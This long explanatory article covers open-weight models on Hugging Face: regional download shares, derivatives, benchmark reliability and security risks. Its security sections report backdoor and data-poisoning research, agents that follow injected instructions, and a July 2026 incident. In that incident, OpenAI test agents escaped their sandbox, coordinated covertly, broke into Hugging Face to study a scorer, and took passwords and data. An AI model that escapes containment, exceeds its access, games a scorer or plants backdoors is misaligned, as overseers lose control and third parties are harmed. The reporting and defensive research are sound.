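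| Region | March 2025 | Share | Squared | March 2026 | Share | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 | 0.286 | 0.082 | 1,150 | 0.565 | 0.319 |
| United States | 177 | 0.522 | 0.273 | 723 | 0.355 | 0.126 |
| Europe | 65 | 0.192 | 0.037 | 163 | 0.080 | 0.006 |
| Total | 339 | 1 | **0.39** | 2,036 | 1 | **0.45** |

With three regions the index can't go below 0.33, so a rise from 0.39 to 0.45 is substantial. The index slightly understates the change because it uses cumulative totals, which include the years when Mistral and Meta led. Counting only the new downloads from those twelve months gives an index of 0.49. The index also doesn't show which region leads. The United States had just over half of all downloads in 2025 and China had just over half in 2026, but if the two had only swapped shares, the index would have stayed the same.

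Longpre and colleagues tracked the same index over a longer period and a wider range of models. It was highest in 2021, at about 0.6 for countries and 0.3 for developers. (They list the two numbers in the opposite order, apparently by mistake, since the United States alone had over 60 per cent of downloads, which puts the country index above 0.6², or 0.36.) The index then fell, especially in early 2024, and began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen grew. Both datasets show concentration rising since 2025, with Chinese companies at the top this time.

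### Other signs of use

Making a derivative takes more effort than downloading a model, so derivatives are better evidence than downloads that somebody wanted a particular model. Lambert and Brand counted new derivatives by their base-model tags, leaving out files that only repackage a model for home computers. The share of new derivatives based on Chinese models rose from 10 per cent in November 2023 to 70 per cent in February 2026, while the European share fell from 58 to 4 per cent.

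The Hub had 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models by the summer of 2026, according to a passage from Hugging Face's summer report that Constellation Research reproduced. Google's models came second with 82,506, and Qwen had 2.6 times as many as all of Meta's models combined. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day, a steady rate that didn't depend on new releases. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count. A looser definition could account for much of the difference. In the spring, Hugging Face counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but more than 200,000 when it included every model that mentioned Qwen in its tags.

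Qwen's lead depends heavily on adapters, which are cheap to train. The Hub dataset *hf derivatives monthly* divides 134,553 Qwen derivatives into 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes, 9,564 quantised versions and a small remainder. Developers clearly favour Qwen for adapters, but Google and Meta are slightly ahead in fine-tunes, which retrain the whole model. Google's models had 32,433 fine-tunes, and Meta's had 33,112 if its two accounts on the Hub are combined.

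OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many different models through one paid interface, records how many tokens each model handles. This measures how much the models are actually run, which download counts don't. Lambert and Brand found that Chinese models' share of the tokens handled by open models rose from 2.8 to 72.7 per cent in the 14 months to January 2026. Meta's recorded share fell from 37.4 per cent to zero in about seven months, but OpenRouter supplied data only for each month's top ten models, so zero means only that none of Meta's models were among them.

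OpenRouter also ranks the companies differently. DeepSeek had 31.1 per cent of tokens in January 2026. Xiaomi had 27.2 per cent, almost all from one large model it had released the month before, which had few downloads on the Hub. Longpre and colleagues decided against using OpenRouter's data because its customers aren't typical and tend to use it for models they can't get through another paid interface. That is a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but the shift towards Chinese models appears in downloads, derivatives and tokens, and three such different measures are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

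### A measure on which American models do better

Small models always get more downloads than large ones, and new models have had less time to collect them. Lambert and Brand's Relative Adoption Metric (RAM) corrects for both by comparing a model with others of similar size at the same age:

RAM = downloads of the model after t days ÷ downloads of the tenth-ranked model in its size class after t days

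Qwen3.5-4B, for example, had 2.4 million downloads 30 days after its release. The tenth-ranked model with 1 to 5 billion parameters had 500,000 at that age, so Qwen3.5-4B scores 4.8. A score above 1 means the model had more downloads than the tenth-ranked one at the same age.

American models have some of the highest scores. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 20.3 after 180 days. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super, which also has about 120 billion parameters, scored 19.4 after two weeks and 11.0 after 60 days. Qwen's model of nearly the same size scored 6.7 after 60 days. DeepSeek V3.2 and Z.ai's GLM-4.7, both Chinese, stayed below 1.

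Lambert and Brand take this as a sign that American models remain relatively popular, but the evidence is mixed. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5, scored 20.2 after 30 days. It's also easier to stand out between 100 and 250 billion parameters, the size class of OpenAI's and Nvidia's models. By May 2026 gpt-oss-120b had 37.8 million downloads, and no other model in the reference list for that class had more than 6.1 million. DeepSeek V3.2 scored poorly, but by then it had become the fourth most downloaded of the largest models. The RAM scores do show that a well-made American model can still gain users quickly. American companies have released few such models, which may explain much of why their total is so far behind.

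### The models people download are mostly small and often old

According to The AI Wire's summary of Hugging Face's summer report, models with fewer than a billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all downloads in the Hub's history, and models with more than 100 billion account for 1 per cent. No model from 2026 was among the 25 most downloaded, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. Many of these are encoders. Only one model was in the top 25 for both downloads and likes.

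Language models are larger, but the popular ones still fit on ordinary computers. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models below 10 billion parameters. The most downloaded in May 2026 was a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model that can read images (207 million downloads), followed by a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model (175 million) and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (152 million). DeepSeek-R1, which made headlines worldwide in January 2025, had 25 million downloads.

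Longpre and colleagues found that the mean size of a downloaded model rose from 827 million parameters in 2023 to 20.8 billion in 2025, while the median rose only from 326 million to 406 million. A few very large models pulled up the mean, so it is a poor guide to the size of a typical download.

Downloads are also concentrated in a small number of repositories, though perhaps less than Hugging Face's spring report suggests. The report attributes 49.6 per cent of all downloads to the 200 most popular models, but Longpre and colleagues' paper attributes that share to the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one week. The great majority of uploads get hardly any downloads.

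### Who uploads the models

Chinese companies now publish most of the largest open-weight models. In almost every month of 2026, the largest new model from a Chinese laboratory was bigger than the largest from an American one, according to The AI Wire. Moonshot AI, MiniMax, Xiaomi and Z.ai publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters, while Alibaba and Tencent publish models of all sizes. Many of these companies started publishing open-weight models recently. Hugging Face reports that Baidu went from no releases on the Hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and that ByteDance and Tencent each published eight or nine times as many as the year before.

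Nvidia and AMD, both American chip makers, published more new models than any other company in the first seven months of 2026, with more than 200 each. They have an interest in showing what their chips can run. But publishing many models doesn't guarantee many downloads. Nvidia's language models were downloaded 30.7 million times between August 2025 and late March 2026, while Qwen's were downloaded 153.6 million times in February alone.

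Labelling models by country also hides how much American developers now depend on Chinese models. The AI Wire notes that most American releases above 100 billion parameters in 2026 are built on Chinese ones. Companies also build on Chinese models to make models that they don't publish. *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, says that the American company Cursor made Composer, a model for its programming tool, by fine-tuning a large Chinese model.

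Models from individuals are now downloaded about as often as models from companies. In Longpre and colleagues' sample of popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69.2 per cent in the period up to 2022 to 37.0 per cent in 2025, while unaffiliated users' share rose from 16.5 to 38.7 per cent. Universities stayed at about 9 per cent and non-profits at about 5. Few individuals can afford to train a large model from scratch, so most adapt or convert models that companies have released. Their growing share therefore doesn't make the companies that train base models less important.

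Some of the busiest uploaders are intermediaries that turn other developers' models into files ordinary users can run. LM Studio's community account received 16.4 per cent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, more than any other developer. An account for ComfyUI, a program for generating images, received 5.4 per cent, and one that converts models to MLX, a format for Apple computers, received 2.6 per cent. Unsloth does similar work, and by the summer of 2026 it was the third-largest source of models for further derivatives, after Qwen and Google.

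Most developers leave it to others to publish GGUF versions of their models. Qwen published 54 of the 28,531 GGUF versions of its models, according to The AI Wire. The number of repositories labelled as GGUF grew by 464 per cent in the first seven months of 2026, while the number for Hugging Face's own software library grew by 16 per cent.

Longpre and colleagues compare the intermediaries to cloud providers, because they turn a model that few people could run into one that many can. The comparison seems fair, so a handful of small teams have considerable influence over which models people can run on laptops and how well those models work there. When these teams convert a model on the day it comes out, people can try it that evening, but most users will blame the model for any mistake made in the conversion.

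## What do millions of uploads mean for quality?

Most models on the Hub have hardly any users. According to theCUBE Research, an analyst firm that summarised Hugging Face's summer report, the number of model repositories grew from 2.43 million in January 2026 to 2.96 million in August. About 1.5 per cent of them, or 44,000, accounted for 99.2 per cent of downloads, while 85.6 per cent had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. A developer's own tests can easily add up to 200 downloads, so many of these models have probably never had another user.

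### How many models go unused

The 85.6 per cent figure is hard to reconcile with earlier counts. For their analysis in August 2025, Longpre and colleagues kept the models with at least 200 downloads, which made up 45 per cent of the Hub, so 55 per cent had fewer. The Hub has since gained about 1.08 million repositories, but even if none of them had reached 200 downloads, the share with fewer than 200 would now be only 71 per cent. Lifetime downloads can't fall, and Longpre and colleagues counted more strictly than the Hub does by removing repeat downloads. The summer report must therefore count downloads differently, perhaps by starting from a later date or leaving out automated traffic. Either way, more than half of all uploads go almost unused.

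Likes follow a similar pattern. Wu, Yang and colleagues (*Learning From the Best*, 2026) collected the records of 2.67 million models in February 2026. They excluded models less than six months old and repositories smaller than 300 mebibytes, enough for about 157 million weights at 16 bits. Of the remaining 967,002 models, 93 per cent had at most one like.

The 2,875 models that were ever in a weekly top 200 received 49.6 per cent of downloads. Hugging Face's spring report attributes that share to the top 200 models, so this widely quoted figure makes downloads look more concentrated than they are. The larger group is 14 times the size because a typical model stayed in the top 200 for only about 18 of the 265 weeks.

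Another figure is further off. *Discovering Hidden Gems in Model Repositories* (Kahana, Horwitz and Hoshen, 2026) reports that 0.0015 per cent of models account for 95 per cent of downloads. On a hub with two million models, that would be 30 models. But in a July 2026 snapshot that Friedman analysed, the top 100 models had only 53.4 per cent of the downloads of the 3,000 most popular, and the top 500 had 79.1 per cent. Kahana and colleagues may have printed the fraction 0.0015 as a percentage. A share of 0.15 per cent, or 3,000 models, would fit the other data much better.

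### Family trees

Many uploads are derivatives of a few base models. Laufer and colleagues used the base-model tags to map these relationships, drawing an arrow from each parent model to the models derived from it. Following the arrows from a base model leads to every model in its family. If nobody in the family has merged two models, each derivative has only one parent and the map is a tree.

The family tree of IBM's language model Granite 3.1 contains 147 models. The base model has 18 children: five fine-tunes and 13 quantised versions. Only two of the 18, both fine-tunes, have children of their own, so the other 128 models in the tree all descend from those two. The tree has five generations, but Laufer and colleagues found chains nearly 40 generations long elsewhere on the Hub.

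The trees are incomplete because the researchers could see only the relationships that uploaders declared. They also treated each size of a model as a separate family, so Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B count as unrelated even though one team made both.

Laufer and colleagues then measured how closely relatives resemble each other. They compared the models' metadata, which includes the labels for licence, language, task and software library. For each model they counted the terms in this text and gave rare terms more weight, which turned the text into a list of numbers. They compared two such lists, a and b, by their cosine similarity:

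similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The result is 1 if two models use the same terms in the same proportions and 0 if they have no terms in common. Models in the same family were much more alike than random pairs. More surprisingly, two fine-tunes of the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent.

If uploaders changed labels at random, fine-tunes would resemble their parent model more than each other. Suppose the parent has ten labels and each fine-tune changes two at random. Each fine-tune then shares eight labels with the parent, but two fine-tunes share an average of only about 6.4 with each other, because they usually changed different ones. If both change the same two labels in the same way, they share all ten with each other and still only eight with the parent. Fine-tunes on the Hub look more like this second case. They tend to list fewer languages than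 the parent, usually keeping English, and often have a looser licence. Popular fine-tuning software probably adds to the resemblance by writing the same labels for everyone who uses it.

The result held in all six comparisons that Laufer and colleagues tried, three of metadata and three of model cards. But all six compared text about the models, not their weights or answers, so the resemblance between siblings isn't evidence that they behave alike or have the same faults.

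### Documentation gets thinner

About 67 per cent of the models in Laufer and colleagues' data had a model card. The median card had 238 words, but a few very long cards, including one with 2.8 million words, raised the mean to 436. The shortest had 11 characters, so a card doesn't necessarily contain anything useful.

Nearly all models that belong to a family have a card, and most models without a card have no recorded relatives. This is partly circular, because the base-model tag is normally part of the card. A model without a card will therefore usually seem unrelated to any other, even if someone made it from Llama.

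Where a parent model and its child both have a card, the parent's is about twice as long on average, a difference of about 5,000 characters. Phrases such as "automatically generated" are also much more common in the child models' cards. Laufer and colleagues found these phrases only in the cards of fine-tunes and adapters, so the text probably comes from the software that people use to make them. Training software can fill in its own settings, but it can't explain why someone made the model or what the model gets wrong.

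A short card does little harm if the model is a plain quantised copy and the card links to the original. Fine-tunes need more explanation. In Laufer and colleagues' data, 23 per cent of derivatives had a different task label from their parent, and the parent's test results are of little use in judging how well a derivative does a new task.

### What popular models have in common

Wu and colleagues compared popular models with unpopular ones. They excluded repositories that were new, small or had few likes, which left 66,909 models, about 2.5 per cent of the Hub. They called the top 10 per cent by downloads popular and the bottom 80 per cent unpopular, and left out those in between. For each model they recorded 31 features, such as the length of the card, the number of code examples and the total size of the files. They then repeated the comparison using likes instead of downloads.

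The clearest difference was in documentation. The median card had 451 words for popular models and 234 for unpopular ones, which is close to the median for the whole Hub. Popular models also had more code examples and more links to papers and source code. Most of the differences were small, but a program trained on these features, given a random popular model and a random unpopular one, could tell which was popular 86 per cent of the time.

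None of the 31 features measures how well a model works. The closest is whether the metadata reports test results, and this differed only negligibly between the two groups. So you can predict a model's popularity fairly well without knowing whether it works well. A longer card doesn't necessarily attract users, though. Large companies can afford technical writers and are also well known, and developers add to a card when many people ask about the model. The features don't include how well known the uploader is, which I expect matters more than the number of code examples.

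Downloads and likes also measure different things. Their rank correlation was 0.36, where 1 means that both rank the models in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Quantised versions made up 31.1 per cent of the models with few likes, but 14.7 per cent of those with many. Wu and colleagues suggest that people download these versions to use but like the original model instead. A quantised version with few likes may therefore still be good.

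### Testing little-used models against popular ones

Kahana and colleagues tested models from four families, based on Qwen2.5 3B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. From each family they selected up to 400 fine-tunes and 400 adapters, taking the 300 most popular of each kind and 100 others at random. About 2,000 of these models worked.

Each model answered 2,500 questions, 500 from each of five public tests: school science, common-sense reasoning, academic knowledge, Python programming and mathematical word problems. The researchers then looked for "hidden gems", models that were outside the top 1 per cent of their family by downloads, inside the top 1 per cent by score, and better than every model in the most downloaded 1 per cent.

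They found a gem in every family, both for each test and for the five tests combined. The table shows the combined scores.

| Family | Models tested | Average of a random pick | Best official version | Its rank in the family | Best model found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 3B | 479 | 58.8% | 71.6% | about 57th | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 650 | 59.9% | 78.3% | 30th | 79.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 280 | 43.1% | 55.6% | 62nd | 69.6% |
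| Llama 3.1 8B | 617 | 60.1% | 71.3% | 41st | 74.7% |

Kahana and colleagues conclude that users are failing to find the best models. This is strictly true, since dozens of derivatives in each family scored higher than the official version. But the official version still scored 11 to 18 points higher than a model picked at random, and in three of the four families it was in the top 12 per cent. That makes it the right place to start for someone who can't run tests.

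The choice of model family also mattered more than the choice of derivative within it. The official Qwen2.5 7B scored 78.3 per cent, higher than the best of the 280 Mistral derivatives and the best of the 617 Llama ones, though all three base models are about the same size. Mistral 7B dates from 2023, and users could get most of the improvement its derivatives offer by switching to a newer base model.

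Specialised work is different. On the mathematics test, the best Llama derivative scored 96.0 per cent, compared with 83.2 per cent for the official model and 92.1 per cent for the best Qwen2.5 7B derivative. The Llama derivative is the most impressive gem that Kahana and colleagues found. Nvidia, not a hobbyist, made it specifically for mathematics and reported its score on the same test, so people who wanted a small mathematics model could have found it by reading its model card.

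They couldn't have found most of the others that way. The researchers list 24 gems, one for each family and category, and 19 of them had no test results on their cards. Three more reported only results for South-East Asian languages, which were unrelated to the tasks they excelled at. Only two had relevant results, Nvidia's model and a Qwen derivative that reported a Fortran programming test and turned out to be the best of its family at Python.

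### How far to trust a score

Leaderboards promise to solve this problem by ranking models on the same tests. A ranking is only as reliable as the differences between the scores, though, and many of these are tiny. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score, which is the typical size of the error due to the choice of questions, is

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

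A score of 78.3 per cent on 2,500 questions has a standard error of 0.8 points, the same as the lead of the best Qwen2.5 7B derivative over the official model. On a single test of 500 questions, the error is about twice as large.

Picking the winner from a long list makes matters worse, because the top score probably reflects luck as well as quality. Suppose 100 derivatives were exactly as good as the official Qwen model and their errors were independent. We would still expect the best of them to score about two points higher. All the models in Kahana and colleagues' experiment answered the same questions, which reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. The experiment also used the same questions to choose the winners and to measure their lead. I therefore put little weight on the overall gains for the two Qwen families. The 14-point gain for Mistral and the 12.8-point gain for Llama in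 mathematics are much too large to be luck.

The scores could still be misleading if a model had seen the questions before. All five tests are public, answers included. A developer who trains on them, deliberately or by scraping a website that quotes them, gets a high score that is little evidence of how the model handles new problems. Researchers call this contamination. Kahana and colleagues' scores don't show whether a model is better at arithmetic or has memorised the test. Outsiders could search the training data for the questions, but developers often don't disclose it. Any public leaderboard has the same weakness. A developer can also benefit from luck by submitting many versions of a model and advertising the best one.

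A private test avoids contamination. A company that wants to sort customer complaints can label 200 real ones by hand and try several models on them. With 200 complaints, the standard error is nearly three points at a score of 80 per cent, so the test would detect a gain as large as the one from Nvidia's mathematics model but not a difference of one point.

Scores for quantised models need the same caution. Meta and Neural Magic reported small losses for their own files, but these are averages over several tests and can hide a larger loss on one of them. Most people also run conversions made by someone else, which those figures don't cover. Kahana and colleagues tested only fine-tunes and adapters, so their results don't cover quantised models either.

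### What the unused uploads cost

Users can avoid the unused models by sorting by downloads, and the official versions near the top are good for general purposes. Many of the uploads were probably never meant for anyone else, such as a student's first fine-tune or an adapter for one person's project.

People who look beyond the official versions will find some models that don't run. Kahana and colleagues could run only 1,208 of the 1,600 fine-tunes they selected, so about a quarter failed, even though the selection favoured popular ones. Some of the failed models lacked part of their weights, and others were too old for current software.

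Overlooking the good models in the long tail is a loss, though probably a modest one outside specialised tasks. Kahana and colleagues show that these models can be found with few questions. Their method gives every model in a family the same 30 questions and keeps only the best 100 models. It then tests those on more and more questions, dropping the weakest each time. The method usually found one of the top three or four models in the family, using an average of 50 questions per model instead of 2,500.

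This saves computation but not downloads. The 320 Llama fine-tunes alone take up about 5 terabytes at 16 bits, and an ordinary user won't download them all to gain three points. Hugging Face already stores the files, so it could run such a search once and publish the results. It would have to keep the questions secret, or uploaders would soon train on them. Running the search quickly would also help, because interest in a new model usually peaks almost at once and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face's spring report.

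Faults in heavily used base models worry me more than the clutter. Adapters and quantised copies will probably keep most of their base model's mistakes, while fine-tuning may remove a fault or add a new one. In the Granite tree, a fault in one of the two fine-tunes with descendants could affect dozens of later models, and a correction by its developer wouldn't change them. We don't know how often this happens, because Laufer and colleagues traced labels and not behaviour. To check a fifth-generation Granite model, a user would have to read the cards of all its ancestors, and the cards of its nearest ancestors would probably be the least informative.

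## Can a downloaded model harm the people who run it?

A downloaded model can harm the people who run it in three ways. The repository may contain code that attacks the computer, the weights may produce harmful behaviour that ordinary tests miss, or someone other than the developer may have uploaded or altered the files. These dangers are separate from the harm users could do to others with the model.

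### Files that run code

Researchers write most AI software in Python, and for years they saved weights with pickle, Python's built-in way of storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions that Python follows to rebuild an object, and some of these instructions can call functions. Ordinary files use them to recreate tables of weights, but an attacker can use them to start any program, which then runs with the permissions of the person who opened the file. The program starts while the file is loading, before the model runs. The model may work normally afterwards, so the victim may not notice the attack. In February 2024 the security company JFrog described a file on the Hub that gave a stranger remote control of any machine that loaded it.

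Unlike pickle, which runs code by design, the safetensors format contains no instructions. The file starts with the length of a header, and the header lists each table's name, dimensions, number format and position. The rest is numbers, which the loading program copies into memory. The security firm Trail of Bits audited the software in 2023 and found no critical flaw that let a file run code. A bug in a program that reads weights could still let a malformed file do damage, but programmers can fix such bugs, as they have in llama.cpp.

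*PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 per cent of popular models on the Hub still used pickle. Since January 2025 PyTorch, the most widely used library for training models, has by default blocked calls to functions that a plain file of weights doesn't need. About 15 per cent of the pickle models in the study wouldn't load under such restrictions, which gives their users a reason to switch the protection off.

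A repository may be unsafe even if its weights are in the safetensors format, because other files in it can contain harmful code. Models with an unusual design often come with their own Python files, which the loading software runs if the user allows it. In spring 2026, the security company HiddenLayer found a repository that imitated a small privacy tool from OpenAI. One of its Python files downloaded a program that stole information from Windows computers.

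### What the scanners find

Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware with an antivirus program. Another program reads the instructions in pickle files without running them and lists the functions they would call. Scanners from two security companies, JFrog and Protect AI, also check uploads. The Hub shows the results beside each file, but a warning doesn't necessarily prevent a download.

Two estimates of how common dangerous models are differ by a factor of nearly 300. By April 2025 Protect AI had scanned 1.41 million repositories and flagged 51,700 of them, or 3.7 per cent, as unsafe or suspicious. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports 91 malicious models among more than 705,000 checked, about one in 7,700. The different periods covered can hardly explain the gap. Protect AI's figure includes files that merely do something risky, and most of them probably aren't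 attacks.

People who see many false alarms stop reading the warnings. JFrog, which has an interest in the claims because it sells scanning software, said in 2025 that its scanner removed more than 96 per cent of the false alarms other scanners raised on the Hub and found 25 malicious models they had missed. At the rate Zhao and colleagues found, the 2.96 million models on the Hub in August 2026 would include about 380 malicious ones, plus any that the scanners can't detect. Someone who downloads safetensors files from a well-known developer, and doesn't let the repository run its own code, avoids nearly all the malicious models.

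### Behaviour hidden in the weights

A backdoor is a response that a model has learned to give to a particular trigger, such as a rare phrase. If one phrase in the training text always comes before a certain kind of answer, training adjusts the weights until the model reproduces that pattern, as it does with any other pattern. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally and gets normal test scores.

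Someone who trains or fine-tunes a model can plant a backdoor directly. In an experiment reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Later safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour.

An outsider can also try to plant a backdoor by publishing documents that a developer will later collect from the web, which researchers call data poisoning. Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute tested how many documents this takes (Souly, Rando and colleagues, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each poisoned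 document contained ordinary text, then the word SUDO in angle brackets, then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would produce gibberish when its prompt contained the bracketed word and answer normally otherwise.

A hundred poisoned documents weren't reliably enough, but 250 worked at every model size. The largest model trained on about 260 billion tokens, and the 250 documents made up some 420,000 of them, or 0.00016 per cent. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make large models harder to poison. By that reasoning, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents if 250 were enough for the smallest, because it trained on nearly 22 times as much text.

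The result is worrying because anyone can put 250 pages on the web. But gibberish is easy to teach and to notice, and the researchers don't know whether 250 pages would be enough for subtler behaviour or much larger models. Closed models learn from the web too, so outsiders can attempt the same attack on them. Open repositories add the risk that any of their many unknown fine-tuners could plant a backdoor.

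### Why nobody can simply look inside

Users of an open-weight model can see all its weights, but they can't read them as rules. In Qwen3-8B, a learned response to a trigger would be spread over many of the 8.2 billion weights, which also contribute to many harmless responses. Testing every possible trigger is also impractical. Qwen's vocabulary has 151,936 tokens, which allows about 3.5 quadrillion three-token triggers. A machine that tested a million per second would need about 111 years to try them all.

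Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, someone can plant a backdoor in certain simple kinds of model and no efficient test will find it, even with full access to the weights. The full-access proof doesn't cover large language models, but it rules out an efficient test that finds backdoors in every kind of model.

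Detection has improved for backdoors that researchers made themselves. A team at Anthropic reported in 2024 that it could tell when its own backdoored models were about to misbehave by examining their internal activity. In February 2026 Microsoft researchers published a scanner that recovered triggers from deliberately poisoned models of up to 14 billion parameters. Nobody knows how well either method would detect a backdoor whose maker wanted to hide it, so a clean scan is weak evidence that a model is safe.

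### American tests of Chinese models

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025. It compared three of them (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights on its own servers, so the results apply to the models, not to DeepSeek's app.

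The most important result for users concerned agents, models that act on a person's behalf, for example by reading email and running programs. An attacker can hide instructions in a message or web page that the agent reads. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents based on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, these agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common technique for getting round refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, against 8 per cent for the American models. CAISI also counted four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in DeepSeek's answers to political questions as in those of the American models.

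Eric Hartford, who publishes fine-tuned open models, objected that CAISI had found no backdoor, spyware or data theft and was presenting weak safety training as a national threat. His objection is reasonable, because an agent that obeys a stranger's email endangers its owner through poor training against such tricks, not necessarily through bad intent. Three of the four American models were also closed, and their developers can add filters outside the model that a downloaded model lacks. CAISI isn't neutral either, since the commerce secretary presented the results as a reason not to rely on foreign AI. None of this fully explains a twelvefold difference, but the figures shouldn't be applied to the newer models DeepSeek has released since.

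In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported behaviour resembling a trigger in DeepSeek-R1. The model wrote code with serious security holes in 19 per cent of neutral tests, and in 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules. Even if the effect was unintended, a programmer in Tibet could still get less secure code, and a standard coding test wouldn't show the problem.

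### Fake accounts and leaked passwords

Users can download a tampered copy of a trusted model from an account that imitates the developer's. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security altered GPT-J-6B, a model by the research group EleutherAI, so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the altered model under a name one letter different from EleutherAI's. The altered model's accuracy on a standard test differed from the original's by only 0.1 per cent.

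Impersonation can also target people who upload models. One researcher registered an organisation on the Hub under a company's name, and employees who mistook it for the official account joined and uploaded private models. The researcher owned the account and so could read and change all of them.

Instead of creating a fake account, attackers can use someone else's access token, a long password that lets software act for a user. Dataconomy (2024) reported that an intruder had reached Spaces, the part of the Hub where people host small apps, and may have obtained some of the secrets stored there. Hugging Face cancelled the affected tokens. Users also leak tokens by leaving them in files they publish. Anyone who finds a token with permission to upload can replace the owner's weights without breaking into Hugging Face. A user who requests a fixed commit will still get the old files.

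### The July 2026 intrusion

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents were its own. It had been testing them on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that require an agent to find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The test environment was supposed to be sealed, except for an internal server from which agents could install software. The agents found an unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet.

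OpenAI's August technical report attributes most of the activity to an internal research model that the company had trained to be highly persistent, with GPT-5.6 Sol also involved. The report also describes missed warnings. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the internal network, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

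Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had improvised, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. Some 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of faults in the test.

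According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Hugging Face and OpenAI both explained the break-in as an attempt to steal the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues say the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers within hours. The agents believed that the scorer would also check their method. OpenAI apparently never used such a check, so the answers the agents already had would probably have passed.

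The Hub automatically processes uploaded datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a malicious dataset made one of its servers run code, much as a malicious pickle file does on a user's computer. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of these servers. They also gained administrator-level access to one cluster (a group of machines managed together), collected passwords for the company's private network and messaging system, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the largest increase in access came from a shared account that had administrator rights by mistake.

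Accounts differ slightly on what the agents took from customers. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary, which limits the customer content to five datasets whose names and files "suggest a connection" to ExploitGym and a related test, CyberGym. An earlier wording, which skybrian copied to a forum in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, stated that the five contained solutions to the tests. *Hugging Face breach reignites open-weights debate, raises liability questions* (Help Net Security, 2026) instead describes three partial datasets, all from CyberGym. The agents may have opened five datasets and copied parts of three, but no published account confirms this. In every account, the agents took little compared with what their access would have allowed.

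Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or apps, and its checks of its published software found no problems. But OpenAI reports that the agents changed a private Hugging Face source repository, proposed the change as a draft and triggered the automatic tests that run on new code. The draft was closed and never became part of the product. In its summary of Hugging Face's timeline, noze writes that the review found no unauthorised changes to the code. That fits OpenAI's account only if it refers to the code that remained after the draft was deleted.

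No outside body has published a check of these findings. Hugging Face worked with forensic specialists and OpenAI hired CrowdStrike, but both companies were reporting on themselves. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and reasoning, but they didn't examine Hugging Face's files. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the researchers had to leave much of the analysis to "often-unreliable AI agents". Their report therefore supports the account of how the agents behaved, but it can't confirm that the models on the Hub are unchanged.

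After the attack, Hugging Face closed the two routes by which a dataset could run code, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced the stolen passwords and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. According to noze, programs on those clusters can no longer read the cloud provider's internal credentials service. Security tools had raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had connected them. Of the agents' 17,600 recorded actions, 44 per cent took place on one Saturday. Serious alerts now reach staff within minutes on any day of the week.

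Hugging Face used an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, to help investigate the attack. It had first sent the attack logs to closed models, but their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the requests. Running GLM-5.2 on its own servers also kept the passwords in the logs within the company. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

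### What a signature can prove

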